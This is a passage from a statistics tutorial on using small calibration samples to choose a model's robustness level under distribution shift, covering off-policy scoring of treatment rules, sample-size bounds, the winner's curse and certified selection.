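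If the deployment population is probably much like the source, or if a robust model would be costly to introduce, it makes sense to require evidence before switching from ERM. If a substantial shift is likely, there is no reason to favor ERM by default, and it makes more sense to choose the model with the best score. The default can also be a robust model, such as one that has worked at similar sites. *Identifying and Fitting Eclipse Maps of Exoplanets with Cross-Validation* (2024) used a one-standard-error rule to compare different kinds of model but took the best score when tuning the strength of a penalty, because there was no prior reason to prefer a stronger or weaker one.

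Another rule needs no default. *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* (2024) adds one standard error to each candidate's estimated loss and picks the lowest total. This penalises candidates whose losses vary widely from case to case, which can be useful when outcomes are amounts of money or changes in a blood count. With simple error counts, the rule just picks the candidate with the fewest errors, as long as error rates are below one half.

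An analyst can also put off choosing a single candidate. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) describes how to use paired differences to build a set of candidates that contains the best one with a chosen probability, such as 95%, in large samples. If the set includes both ERM and the most robust candidate, the analyst cannot tell from the sample how much robustness is needed. The analyst can then use the default or collect more labels.

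In the example, the two main rules disagree only about 2.5 and 5, and the observed difference between those models is one error in 60. The true difference could still be important, because the range within two standard errors of the observed gap runs from about 7 percentage points in favour of 2.5 to about 10 in favour of 5.

### Drawing the calibration set

The safest design is a simple random sample of the cases the model will handle. Each candidate's average score then estimates its performance in deployment without any adjustment. But a random sample may contain very few cases of a rare class, so analysts often stratify by taking a set number from each class or group. In *Few-shot Adaptation to Distribution Shifts By Mixing Source and Target Embeddings*, Xue, Payani and colleagues (2023) took between 2 and 16 images per class from the new environment in most of their experiments. They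 used these images both to train and to choose settings, so they had to split them into two folds, each with at least one image from every class. A calibration set doesn't need this split, because the analyst doesn't train on it.

Scores from a stratified sample need to be reweighted to match the proportions in deployment. Suppose that 10% of deployment cases are positive, but the sample has 30 positives and 30 negatives. One candidate is wrong on 2 positives and 9 negatives, and another is wrong on 12 positives and 3 negatives. The first makes fewer errors on the sample, 11 compared with 15, but in deployment it would be wrong on about 28% of cases and the second on 13%.

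The sample must also be independent of the training data, which takes some care when the source and deployment populations overlap. In their HIV study, Mo and colleagues trained on both men and women and treated women as the deployment population. They kept 72 women out of training, using 50 for calibration and 22 for the final test. Removing exact duplicates may not be enough to ensure independence. Roberts (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, warns that when evaluation data depend on training data, errors look too small and selection favours overly complex models. For example, a calibration set that includes later visits by patients from the training data may favour the candidates that fit those patients most closely, which will often be the less robust ones.

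One remedy is to set aside a whole block of data, such as a region or a year. According to the same work, this can remove an entire range of inputs from training. The candidates must then extrapolate during calibration, even if the final model, retrained on all the data, will not have to. Their scores would exaggerate the shift, which could lead the analyst to choose too much robustness.

A sample from one site or one week is easy to collect, but it measures the shift only at that place and time. September readings from the air-quality sensor that engineers adjust in summer will look much like the training data, so a calibration set collected then will favour little robustness, and the mistake will show up in January. A sample of cases that users complained about can be biased the other way, because it will probably contain more unusual inputs than the model normally receives. In both situations,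 collecting more examples from the same source reduces the standard error but not the bias.

When the model will run at several sites or through several seasons, the sample should include cases from each, in proportion to expected use or with weights that restore the proportions. Each site's scores are also worth checking separately, because if 1.5 is best at one hospital and 10 at another, 2.5 may have the best pooled score despite being best at neither. Each hospital could choose its own candidate, but would have fewer examples to choose with. Cases from the same hospital also tend to resemble one another, so a standard error calculated as if they were unrelated will be too small for conclusions about hospitals in general.

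### Reading the score curve

Plotting every candidate's score against the robustness parameter shows whether the best score fits a pattern. In the worked example, the errors fall from 21 to 12 and then rise to 16, as expected when both too little and too much robustness do harm. Yates and colleagues suggest giving each candidate an error bar for the difference between its score and the best model's, so the best model has no bar.

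The saved results for each example show which of two things a flat curve means. If the candidates give the same answers on nearly every case, the choice between them hardly matters for cases like those in the sample. If they disagree on many cases but their errors balance out, the choice may matter a lot, and the sample is too small to settle it. Yates and colleagues point out that models with similar scores but weakly correlated losses may each capture something different, in which case a model combining elements of them may do better than any one alone.

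If the best score is at the ERM end of the grid, the sample doesn't support using the candidates' kind of robustness. The shift may be small, or it may be in a direction that these uncertainty sets handle badly. If the best score is at the most robust end, the analyst should check that the winning model performs acceptably before extending the grid. If it does little better than always predicting the most common class, the shift may be too large for any of the candidates.

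In Mo and colleagues' HIV data, the average value for women in the test data generally rose with c and was highest at 16.2, near the top of a grid that ended at 20. Extending the grid would have gained little, because the fitted rules barely changed over the last few steps. However, calibration on samples of 50 women did not select values of c close to 16.2. Mo and colleagues suggest that one reason was a small number of patients with extreme outcomes, who made the scores very noisy. A curve from one small sample can therefore have a clear peak at the wrong value of c.

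An isolated dip in the error curve is suspicious. Suppose the five candidates made 20, 19, 20, 12 and 19 errors. Two models' error counts cannot differ by more than the number of cases on which they disagree, so the fourth model must disagree with the third on at least eight cases and with the fifth on at least seven. That would be odd if the models otherwise change gradually along the grid. The training run may have stopped at an unusual solution, or its random seed may have happened to suit these 60 examples. The analyst can retrain that candidate with a few other seeds and add candidates on either side of it. If the low error count disappears, it came from one training run and is little evidence about the right level of robustness.

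## Scoring treatment rules from a small sample

A treatment rule is harder to score than a classifier because nobody knows what would have happened to a patient under the treatment they did not receive. Trying every candidate rule on new patients may be costly or even dangerous, as Tang and Wiens point out in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), so the scores have to come from patients whose treatment did not depend on the candidates.

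### Inverse-probability weighting

Suppose a trial assigned each of four people to treatment A or B by coin toss. The table shows each person's outcome under each treatment (the numbers are invented, and higher is better). The analyst sees only the outcome under the treatment each person received.

| Person | Outcome under A | Outcome under B | Treatment received | Rule's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
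| 1 | 8 | 4 | A | A |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | B | A |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | A | A |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | A | B |

The rule's value for these people is the average outcome under its choices, (8 + 6 + 3 + 9)/4 = 6.5. The analyst cannot calculate this because only persons 1 and 3 received the treatment the rule chooses. Each had a one-half chance of receiving it, so each counts twice to make up for similar people who got the other treatment. The estimate is (2 × 8 + 2 × 3)/4 = 5.5.

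This method is *inverse-probability weighting*. For a rule d and n people,

score = (1/n) Σ 1[Aᵢ = d(Xᵢ)] · Yᵢ / pᵢ.

Here Yᵢ is the person's outcome, pᵢ is the trial's probability of assigning them the treatment they received, and 1[…] equals 1 if that treatment matches the rule's choice and 0 otherwise. The score is correct on average over the coin tosses. For example, person 2 contributes 6/0.5 = 12 if the coin gives A and 0 if it gives B, which averages to 6, the outcome under the rule. If the chance of A were 0.8, person 2 would contribute 6/0.8 = 7.5 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, which also averages to 6.

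For this to work, everyone must have some chance of receiving the treatment the rule chooses for them, and the assignment must not depend on anything unrecorded that affects the outcome. Assigning treatment by coin toss guarantees both. *Covariate Balancing Value Estimation for Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) also assumes that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome, which would be false for a vaccine that stops people infecting their neighbours.

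The score is right on average but very noisy. Over all possible coin tosses in the example, its standard deviation is 3.4, more than half of the true value. Adding 10 to every outcome would raise the standard deviation to 8.3, even though the better treatment for each person would stay the same. Part of the noise comes from chance variation in how many people match the rule. If persons 1, 2 and 3 matched, the score would be 34/4 = 8.5. Dividing by their total weight, 6, instead of the number of people, 4, would give 5.7. Tang and Wiens use this normalised version because it can be more stable, although it has some bias in small samples.

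This noise can lead the analyst to choose the wrong rule. A rule that differs only in giving person 3 treatment B has a value of 7.5, which is higher by 1. In the trial above, person 3 received A, and the weighted scores put this better rule behind by 1.5. If the coin had given person 3 treatment B, the scores would have put it ahead by 3.5. The average of the two results is correct, but the worse rule wins half the time. If the trial had given person 3 treatment A with probability 0.8, the worse rule would win 80% of the time, and the average would still be correct. *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, by Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill, shows that scores of this type can select the worse of two policies more often than not.

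### A small trial, or inputs alone

Mo and colleagues consider two kinds of calibration set. One is a small randomised trial in the deployment population, which records inputs, treatments and outcomes. They use the trial data to score each candidate with inverse-probability weighting. With 50 people and equal treatment probabilities, about 25 outcomes count towards each candidate's score.

The other kind contains only the inputs of people from the deployment population. The analyst takes the treatment-effect estimate Ĉ from the source data and averages Ĉ(X)d(X) over these people. This plug-in score estimates the *centred value*, which is the value of following the rule minus the value of doing the opposite. The table for the curved boundary also used the centred value. In the four-person example it is 6.5 − 4.5 = 2, twice the rule's gain over choosing at random. The centred value ranks rules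 in the same order as the value does.

Inputs are much easier to collect, because the analyst does not need to treat anyone or wait for outcomes. The plug-in score also avoids the noise that outcomes and random treatment assignment add in a small trial. However, it requires the average treatment effect for people with given inputs to be the same in both populations. Outcomes may still differ in other ways, for instance if everyone in the deployment population would be sicker by the same amount under either treatment.

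The assumption fails if something unrecorded changes the effect and is more common in one population. Mo and colleagues simulate two subgroups that the inputs do not fully identify. For people with the same inputs, the benefit of A over B is 3 points higher in one subgroup than in the other. At the source, 75% of people belong to the subgroup that benefits less. For someone whose inputs lie halfway between the two subgroups' centres, the average benefit of A is then

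0.25 × 1.5 − 0.75 × 1.5 = −0.75,

so B is better. If that subgroup makes up only 10% of the deployment population, the average benefit for the same inputs is 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.2, and A is better. A plug-in score would still count A as a mistake. A trial in the deployment population would reflect the new effect, and in this simulation it led to better choices of c when the mix changed this much.

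Randomising the source trial does not solve this problem. According to *Generalizing conditional average treatment effects from nested randomized trials* (2026), effects estimated from trial data alone may not carry over when other characteristics that change the effect have a different distribution in the target population, as is often the case. The paper's method adjusts for a large set of characteristics but reports effects for a smaller set. An analyst can similarly use more inputs in Ĉ than in the rule. For example, the score for a rule that uses only age and blood pressure can also account for kidney function if both datasets record it.

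Even if the true effect is the same in both populations, Ĉ may be inaccurate where source cases are rare, and a shift makes such cases more common. Mo and colleagues also use the same Ĉ to train the candidates. If it wrongly favours A for some group, training makes the candidates more likely to choose A for that group, and the same error raises their plug-in scores. The calibration set contains no outcomes that could reveal the error.

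### Scores that combine predictions and outcomes

Li, Li and Luedtke, who also suggest building the uncertainty set around the calibration sample, propose more precise ways of scoring a rule. Their estimators use a model m(x, a) that predicts the outcome for a person with inputs x under treatment a. The *augmented* estimator starts with the prediction for the rule's choice and corrects it with the observed outcome when the person received that treatment:

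score = average over the calibration set of { m(X, d(X)) + 1[A = d(X)] · (Y − m(X, A)) / p }.

Suppose the model predicts outcomes of 7, 7, 5 and 8 for the four people under the original rule, an average of 6.75. Person 1 did better than predicted by 1 and person 3 did worse by 2. Doubling these errors gives corrections of +2 and −4, so the score is (27 − 2)/4 = 6.25. The standard deviation over the coin tosses falls from 3.4 to 0.66 because only the corrections for prediction errors depend on the tosses. The comparison with the better rule improves too. If the model predicts 6 for person 3 under B, the better rule scores higher by 1.25 when person 3's coin gives A and by 0.75 when it gives B.

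The score is right on average even if the predictions are inaccurate, as long as the analyst knows the treatment probabilities and fits the model on other data. *CASP* (2026), a paper on choosing policies for recommender systems, proves a similar result for any fixed policy. But a bad model can make the score noisier. For example, a model that predicted 20 for everyone would give the score a standard deviation of 6.8, twice that of simple weighting.

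The augmented estimator uses outcomes only from the calibration set, while Li, Li and Luedtke's *efficient* estimator also uses the source outcomes. It still averages the predictions over the calibration set, but calculates the correction from both datasets. If both trials used the same treatment probabilities, each person's correction is also weighted by how much more common their inputs are in deployment than in the pooled data. "Efficient" means that, under certain conditions, no other estimator in a broad class has a lower variance in large samples.

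A third estimator needs no treatments or outcomes from the deployment population. It averages the predictions over the calibration inputs and computes the correction entirely from the source data, weighting each source person by the density ratio. The analyst can estimate this ratio with a model that predicts which dataset a person came from. With 1,000 source cases and 50 calibration cases, someone with a 20% predicted chance of being in the calibration set has a density ratio of (1,000/50) × (0.2/0.8) = 5. Unlike Mo and colleagues' plug-in score, this inputs-only estimator uses source outcomes to correct errors in the predictions.

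| Score | Data from the deployment population | What must match the source |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | Inputs, treatments, outcomes | Nothing |
| Augmented | Inputs, treatments, outcomes | Nothing |
| Efficient | Inputs, treatments, outcomes | Outcomes, given treatment and inputs |
| Inputs-only | Inputs | Outcomes, given treatment and inputs |
| Plug-in | Inputs | Average treatment effect, given inputs |

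The treatment probabilities may differ between the datasets under any of these scores. The analyst needs outcomes in the calibration set to check them against predictions from the source data, and with 50 people this check would detect only a large difference.

Scoring a candidate on source outcomes can also overstate its performance, because the candidate may have fit random errors in those same outcomes during training. Li, Li and Luedtke therefore recommend *cross-fitting*, which means splitting the data so that no case is used both to train and to score the same model or rule.

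### The simulation

Li, Li and Luedtke compared the scores in a simulation based on Mo and colleagues' example with the curved boundary. Each of 1,000 repetitions had 1,000 source cases, each with ten inputs, and between 50 and 1,000 calibration cases. The shift moved the deployment mean of the first two inputs to (0.734, 1.469). They always scored the ideal rule, which follows the curve exactly. The table shows each score's mean squared error under this shift, which is the average squared difference between the score and the true quantity.

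| Calibration cases | Weighting | Augmented | Inputs-only | Efficient | Plug-in (centred value) | Inputs-only (centred value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.337 | 0.180 | 0.117 | 0.095 | 1.238 | 0.374 |
| 100 | 0.177 | 0.070 | 0.108 | 0.051 | 1.188 | 0.248 |
| 200 | 0.087 | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.027 | 1.181 | 0.135 |
| 500 | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.043 | 0.012 | 1.147 | 0.092 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.034 | 0.006 | 1.136 | 0.079 |

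With 50 cases, the efficient estimator's error is 28% of the error from weighting. Weighting needs about 200 cases to do as well, so using the source data reduces the number of calibration cases needed by roughly three-quarters. The reduction is larger without a shift. In that setting, the efficient and inputs-only estimators both have an error of 0.035 with 50 cases, compared with 0.162 for weighting and 0.154 for the augmented estimator.

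The inputs-only estimator beats the augmented one with 50 cases, but not with 100 or more. With 500, even simple weighting beats the inputs-only estimator. The source data limit its accuracy. For this shift, the average squared density ratio is exp(0.734² + 1.469²), or about 14.8, so the 1,000 source cases carry as much information as about 67 equally weighted ones. By the estimator's variance formula, noise in the source outcomes alone contributes about 0.03 to the error, no matter how many inputs the analyst collects.

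The plug-in score hardly improves with more cases, because additional calibration inputs reduce its variance but not its bias. Li, Li and Luedtke used a causal forest for Ĉ, as Mo and colleagues had done, and found that squared bias made up 80% to 95% of the plug-in's error across their settings, compared with less than 1% for the other scores. The forest probably understates large effects in regions where it has few source cases.

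The last two columns are on a different scale from the others. The centred value is twice the gain over random treatment, so dividing its squared errors by four makes them comparable with those for the value. The plug-in's error with 50 cases then becomes 0.31, close to the 0.337 for weighting. The plug-in was therefore about as accurate as a 50-person trial with simple weighting, but much less accurate than a larger trial.

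Conditions in the simulation favoured the new estimators. The treatment probabilities were known exactly, and the true outcome and the outcome model were both polynomials in the inputs. The treatment rule was also fixed, so it was not scored on its own training data.

### An accurate score and a good choice

The study measured the error in estimates of one fixed rule's value. It did not train candidates at different robustness levels or test whether the better estimators led to a better choice of c. The ideal rule could not have been a candidate because Mo and colleagues' candidates are all linear.

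As with classifiers, errors that all the candidates share do not affect the choice. A score with a small mean squared error can still lead to the wrong choice if its error varies between candidates. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) therefore lists mean squared error separately from a measure of how well the top-scoring policies perform. The relevant measure here is *selection regret*, how much worse the chosen candidate performs in deployment than the best one on the grid.

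Tang and Wiens compared four scoring methods by how well they ranked policies for treating sepsis. Fitted Q evaluation consistently ranked them best. It predicts each policy's long-run outcome with a fitted model instead of reweighting observed outcomes, and these predictions can be biased, as the plug-in's are. The plug-in, despite its large bias, also did about as well as weighting when Mo and colleagues used each to choose c from 50 cases at the shift that Li, Li and Luedtke simulated. The mean squared errors are good evidence that weighting wastes information, but they don't measure how much a better score would improve the final rule.

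### Mo and colleagues' reply

Mo, Qi and Liu (2021), in *Rejoinder*, agree that efficient estimates can perform well when the calibration set grows in proportion to the source data, but doubt that these estimates are useful when the set is small. The efficient and inputs-only estimators both need the density ratio, and the smaller of the two datasets limits how accurately an analyst can estimate it. In Li, Li and Luedtke's simulation, logistic regression had exactly the right form for this ratio because the two populations were normal distributions that differed only in their means, but real populations rarely differ so simply.

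*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift* (Kato, Uehara and Yasui, 2020) combines a more flexible estimate of the ratio with predictions of the outcome. But the rejoinder cites a convergence rate for such an estimate that, at its slowest, would require nearly 16 times as many cases to halve the error.

Errors in the ratio matter less if the outcome model is good, because the bias depends on the product of the two errors. If every estimated ratio is 20% too high and every predicted outcome is off by 0.5, the bias is 0.1, compared with 0.5 from using the predictions alone. The reply therefore gives a reason for caution with the efficient estimator, but doesn't show that it would do worse than weighting at 50 cases. Neither paper tested the efficient estimator with a badly wrong ratio.

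Mo and colleagues also prove that the plug-in is efficient when the calibration set is very small relative to the source data. In that limit, the corrections in the more complicated estimators make no difference. The result requires the error in Ĉ to be small compared with the sampling error of the calibration set. That condition did not hold in Li, Li and Luedtke's simulation. The source had 20 times as many cases as the smallest calibration set, but the plug-in's error was still more than three times that of the inputs-only estimator.

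The strongest argument for weighting on a deployment trial is that it still converges to the right value when outcomes for the same treatment and inputs differ between the populations. The efficient estimator assumes they are the same, and if they aren't, it can converge to the wrong value even with unlimited data. Weighting also avoids sharing individual records, because a hospital can score ready-made candidate rules on its own patients. Pooling requires at least the inputs and estimated effects of each person in the source data.

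The augmented estimator offers much of the same protection with less noise. Li, Li and Luedtke advise fitting its outcome model only on the calibration set if the outcome assumption is doubtful, but 50 people is a small sample for fitting a model with ten inputs. In a randomised trial with known treatment probabilities, the analyst can instead fit the model on the source data and calculate the corrections from the trial data. If source outcomes don't carry over, the score is noisier but still right on average.

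## How many samples a reliable choice needs

An analyst may need a few dozen calibration cases or many thousands. The number depends mainly on how much the candidates differ and whether the analyst wants a guarantee or just a choice that will probably be good.

### A guarantee for any set of candidates

Suppose that there are K candidates, that each one's loss on a case lies between 0 and 1, and that the calibration set is a random sample of m deployment cases. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits how far an average of such losses is likely to fall from its true value. For one candidate,

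P(|average loss on the sample − true loss| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2mt²).

The chance that the estimate for at least one of K candidates is off by t or more is at most K times the bound for a single candidate. Setting this limit equal to δ, the failure probability the analyst will accept, gives t = √(log(2K/δ)/(2m)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every score is then within t of the truth. In that case the chosen candidate's true loss is at most t above its score. Its score is no higher than the score of the truly best candidate, which is at most t above that candidate's true loss. Adding the two errors gives

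selection regret ≤ 2√(log(2K/δ)/(2m)).

For five candidates, 60 cases and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.42. For a classifier, this means only that the chosen model's error rate is at most 42 percentage points higher than the best one's, which is almost useless. The table shows how many cases a tighter guarantee needs at the same δ.

| Guaranteed limit on regret | 5 candidates | 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|
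| 0.10 | 1,060 | 1,520 |
| 0.05 | 4,240 | 6,080 |
| 0.01 | 106,000 | 152,000 |

Comparing ten times as many candidates takes only 43% more cases, because the number of candidates, K, appears inside a logarithm. An analyst therefore saves few cases by leaving useful settings off the grid. Halving the regret takes four times as many cases, because regret falls with the square root of the number of cases, m.

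Oliver and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, used the same inequality to criticise research on training with few labels. They calculated that estimating one model's error to within 1 point with 95% confidence would take nearly 20,000 validation examples. The benchmarks they studied had 1,000 or 4,000 labelled training examples, and the methods often differed by about 1 point or less. To address the objection that comparing two models on the same examples needs fewer, they also measured the differences between several methods on small validation sets of house-number images. With 100 images per set, these differences still varied too much to tell the methods apart.

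*Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification* (2023), a later study, had more encouraging results on four medical image datasets. Tuning on 235 to 600 validation images also improved accuracy on the test images, and the best methods were clearly better than the worst. The two studies' results are compatible, since a sample too small to detect a 1-point difference may still be large enough to detect a 10-point one.

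### Why a smaller set is often enough

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which losses vary as much as possible and the candidates' errors have nothing to do with each other. Candidates trained on the same source data tend to err on the same examples, and those shared errors cancel in a paired comparison. Let g be the true gap in error rate between two classifiers, and d the share of cases on which one is right and the other wrong. The number of cases needed to confirm the gap is roughly

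n = 7.85 (d − g²)/g².

With this constant, a two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The next table applies the formula to the earlier example with 60 calibration cases, comparing each model with the one trained at a robustness parameter of 5. It treats the observed rates as the true ones. The last two columns show how often the worse model would score better on a new sample of 60, and the average loss from choosing it in those cases (the gap times that probability).

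| Robustness parameter | Gap (points) | Cases needed to confirm the gap | Chance that 60 cases favour the worse model | Average cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ERM) | 15.0 | 70 | under 1% | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | 8.3 | 160 | 4% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 230 | 8% | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 1.7 | 3,300 | 35% | 0.6 |

If the analyst scored each model on a separate sample, confirming the 15-point gap would take about 135 cases per model, and confirming the 1.7-point gap about 9,300.

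A set of 60 cases can therefore rule out the bad settings but can't rank the good ones. That is often enough, because confusing two nearly equal models does little harm. The expected regret from choosing among all five models is at most about 1.5 points, the sum of the four average losses in the table, compared with a guarantee of 42 points for the same sample size.

A larger gap between two candidates makes choosing the wrong one worse but less likely. As a result, expected regret is at most about 0.17√(d/m), whatever the size of the gap. With 60 cases (m) and a disagreement rate (d) of 15%, expected regret is highest when the gap is 3.8 points, and even then it is below 1 point.

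Similar candidates also allow a better guarantee. *Bernstein's inequality* takes account of how much the differences vary. If no candidate disagrees with the best one on more than a share d of cases, the regret is below g with probability 1 − δ once

m ≥ 2 log((K − 1)/δ) (d + 2g/3)/g².

For five candidates, d = 0.15 and g = 0.05, this takes about 640 cases instead of 4,240. The analyst can estimate the disagreement rates beforehand by running the candidates on unlabelled deployment inputs.

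The sample sizes in the table are rough because they are based on only a handful of disagreements. If ERM's true disadvantage were 5 points instead of 15, with disagreement on 20% of cases, confirming it would take about 620 cases. Mo and colleagues call 50 cases sufficient for "a reasonably good calibration" in their example with the curved boundary, where the candidates differed greatly. In their HIV data, however, calibration sets of 50 missed the best setting, so 50 cases may not be enough elsewhere.

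### What raises the number

If outcomes can vary by B units instead of 1, guaranteeing the same regret in those units takes B² times as many cases. Rare extreme values are a particular problem because a small sample can miss them. Suppose 2% of patients have outcomes ten times as far from the average as everyone else's. These patients roughly triple the variance, and therefore the sample size needed for a comparison. But more than a third of samples of 50 would contain no such patient, and in those samples the scores would look more precise than they are.

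Small treatment probabilities have a similar effect on treatment rules. Under inverse-probability weighting with outcomes between 0 and 1, a person treated with probability one half contributes between 0 and 2 to the score. The guarantee of 0.05 for five candidates then requires about 17,000 people instead of 4,240. If some treatments have a probability of only 0.1, contributions can reach 10, and the guarantee requires about 424,000 people.

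Pairing also helps less with treatment rules. When two rules disagree about a person, that person's whole outcome counts for one rule or the other, even if the treatment made little difference. Suppose two rules disagree about 20% of people, whose outcomes average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and a coin toss decides each treatment. If one rule's value is higher by 0.5, confirming this takes about 720 people. Subtracting 5 from every outcome before scoring reduces the number to about 90, because it removes most of the noise and leaves the expected difference unchanged. This is the simplest augmented score, which uses the same predicted outcome for everyone.

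An analyst who cares about rare groups separately needs more samples. If a group makes up 5% of deployment cases, a random sample of 60 contains three of its members on average, and none about 5% of the time. Confirming a 15-point gap within that group would take about 1,400 random cases, or 70 if the analyst can sample from the group directly.

A metric that counts only the worst-performing group is even harder to estimate. With five candidates and four groups, all 20 scores must be accurate, and a guarantee of 0.05 takes about 5,350 cases per group. Small samples also tend to overstate the worst group's error. If a model has a 20% error rate in all four groups and the sample contains 15 cases from each, the worst group will appear to have an error rate of about 30% by chance alone.

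### Why the winner's score is too good

The best score in a comparison is usually partly due to luck. Suppose five models each have a true error rate of 20% and make their mistakes independently. On 60 cases, each model's observed error rate has a standard error of 5.2 points. The lowest of the five observed rates will be about 6 points below the true rate on average, so the winner will appear to have an error rate of about 14%. With 50 such models, the lowest observed rate would be nearly 12 points below the true rate.

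*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this effect, in a paper about language-model systems that repeatedly propose changes and keep the best-scoring one. If the candidates' scores have a standard deviation of σ, the winner's score overstates its true performance by an average of

(1 − h²) σ κ, plus any error that all the candidates share.

Here κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal variables (1.16 for five candidates and 2.25 for 50), and h² is the share of the variance in scores that reflects true differences. For the five equal models, h² is zero, so the formula gives 5.2 × 1.16 = 6 points. If true differences accounted for half the variance, the overstatement would be about 4 points. Using fresh data for each round of selection makes the shared error average out to zero, but the rest of the error remains, because the analyst still picks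 whichever candidate happens to score best on the new data.

Selection exaggerates the winner's score less when the candidates are similar. If each pair of the five equal models disagreed on only 12% of cases, the winner would look about 3.7 points too good instead of 6.

Keeping ERM unless a robust model beats it makes the wrong choice less likely, but when a bad model is chosen, the sample overstates its performance by more. Suppose a robust model is truly 5 points worse than ERM and the standard error of the comparison is also 5 points. The robust model will beat ERM in 16% of samples, and in those samples it will look about 2.6 points better on average.

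A setting can be a good choice even if its validation score is too optimistic. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) measured optimistic scores and bad choices separately in published tuning runs. For runs where tuning had found a real improvement at some point, they measured how much of it the final choice lost by following noisy validation scores. About 60% of these runs lost none of it, and 70% lost less than a tenth. In about 10%, however, the final choice was worse than the first setting tried. The runs tuned many kinds of settings and had no deliberate shift between validation and test data, so the percentages may differ for a robustness parameter.

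The simplest way to get an unbiased score is to set aside a separate test sample before choosing. When data are scarce, this leaves few cases for either step. If the analyst chooses on 40 cases and tests on the other 20, a 20% error rate has a standard error of 9 points, and the choice is noisier than it would be with all 60. Schneider and colleagues cite an experiment by Lévesque (2018), who tuned support vector machines on 118 datasets and found that holding out an extra set for the final selection made the chosen models generalise worse.

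*Nested cross-validation* uses the data more fully. The analyst divides the 60 cases into five groups of 12, chooses a candidate on 48 cases, scores it on the remaining 12, and repeats this until each group has been the test set. The candidates don't need retraining. The average score estimates how well the selection procedure performs with 48 cases, and the analyst then makes the final choice on all 60. If the choice differs between rounds, the average doesn't describe any single candidate.

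Neither method corrects a biased way of scoring. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which an analyst uses a fitted model to choose the treatment with the best predicted outcome. The model is accurate on average, past treatments were assigned at random, and the analyst splits the sample, but the chosen treatment has no effect because the model's error is concentrated on the treatment it predicts to be best. A plug-in score for treatment rules can fail in the same way.

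### Certifying that a candidate is good enough

Sometimes the analyst needs to know that the error rate is below a fixed limit, such as the highest rate a hospital will accept. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a set of hypothesis tests. The method was designed for choosing parameters such as a classifier's decision threshold, but it works for any finite list of candidates.

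For each candidate, the analyst tests the hypothesis that its true loss exceeds the limit α. The p-value is an upper bound on the chance of a score at least this good if the hypothesis is true. To account for running K tests, the analyst certifies only candidates whose p-values are at most δ/K, which is the *Bonferroni correction*. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified candidate has a true loss of at most α. The analyst may choose any of them, even after looking at the same data again.

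In the 60-case example, the best of the five models made 12 errors, a rate of 20%. With δ = 0.05, its p-value must be at most 0.01. An exact binomial calculation gives a p-value of 0.0086 for a limit of 35% and 0.057 for a limit of 30%, so the analyst can certify that the model's error rate is at most 35%, but not at most 30%. The model with 13 errors has a p-value of 0.018 for the 35% limit, so it can't be certified at that limit.

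The choice of p-value matters a lot with so few cases. At the 35% limit, Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.067 for the best model, and the tighter bound that Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend for general losses between 0 and 1 gives 0.023. Neither p-value is low enough to certify the model. For simple error counts, the exact calculation is better.

A calibration set can be too small to certify any candidate. A candidate that makes no errors on m cases still has a p-value of (1 − α)^m, the chance that a model with error rate α would get all m right. The table shows the smallest set that could certify such a candidate with δ = 0.05.

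| Limit on the error rate | One candidate | Five candidates, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 21 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |

With five candidates and 60 cases, the analyst cannot certify an error rate below 5% whatever the results.

*Fixed sequence testing* avoids dividing δ among the candidates. The analyst orders the candidates before seeing the calibration data, tests each in turn at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. The order could come from experience at similar sites. In the example, testing the model at 5 and then the one at 2.5 would certify both at the 35% limit. Starting with ERM, whose observed error rate is 35%, would certify nothing. Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow several starting points, with δ divided among them.

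*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) compares certified selection with picking the model with the best score, using 12 classifiers of clothing images. The target was an error rate of at most 20%, and the allowed probability of missing it was 20%. Over 100 random splits of the data, the best-scoring model missed the target in 53% of runs, compared with 3% for certified selection.

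On the same data, certified selection either picks the same model as choosing the lowest observed error or picks none, so it does not find better models. This is because Farzaneh and Simeone chose the lowest-error candidate from the certified set, and their p-value depends only on the observed error rate. If any candidate is certified, the best-scoring one is too. The benefit of certification is that the analyst can tell when there is too little evidence to deploy any of the models.

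The analyst can also test whether a robust model is better than ERM, which is closer to the original question. In the example, the model at 5 was correct in 11 of the 13 cases where it and ERM disagreed, which gives a p-value of 0.011. With four robust models compared with ERM, this is just below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125. Sixty cases were therefore enough to certify an improvement over ERM, although they could not certify an error rate below 30%.

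A certificate applies only to the distribution from which the analyst drew the calibration set, so a certificate from one hospital does not cover another. It also does not show that the chosen candidate is the best one, or that the candidate performs equally well for every group. For outcomes without a fixed range, Angelopoulos and colleagues offer only p-values that become accurate in large samples, which is little help with 50 patients.

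### Choosing which cases to label

If unlabelled deployment inputs are plentiful and labels are expensive, the analyst can compare two yes-or-no classifiers by drawing a random sample of inputs and labelling only the cases on which the models disagree. The other cases do not affect the difference in error rates, so the estimated gap is exactly what it would have been with every case labelled, although the analyst no longer learns either model's overall error rate. Confirming the 1.7-point gap still takes about 3,300 inputs, but only about 385 labels. Confirming the 15-point gap takes about 15 labels. A trial of treatment rules could similarly enrol only people for whom the candidate rules recommend different treatments.

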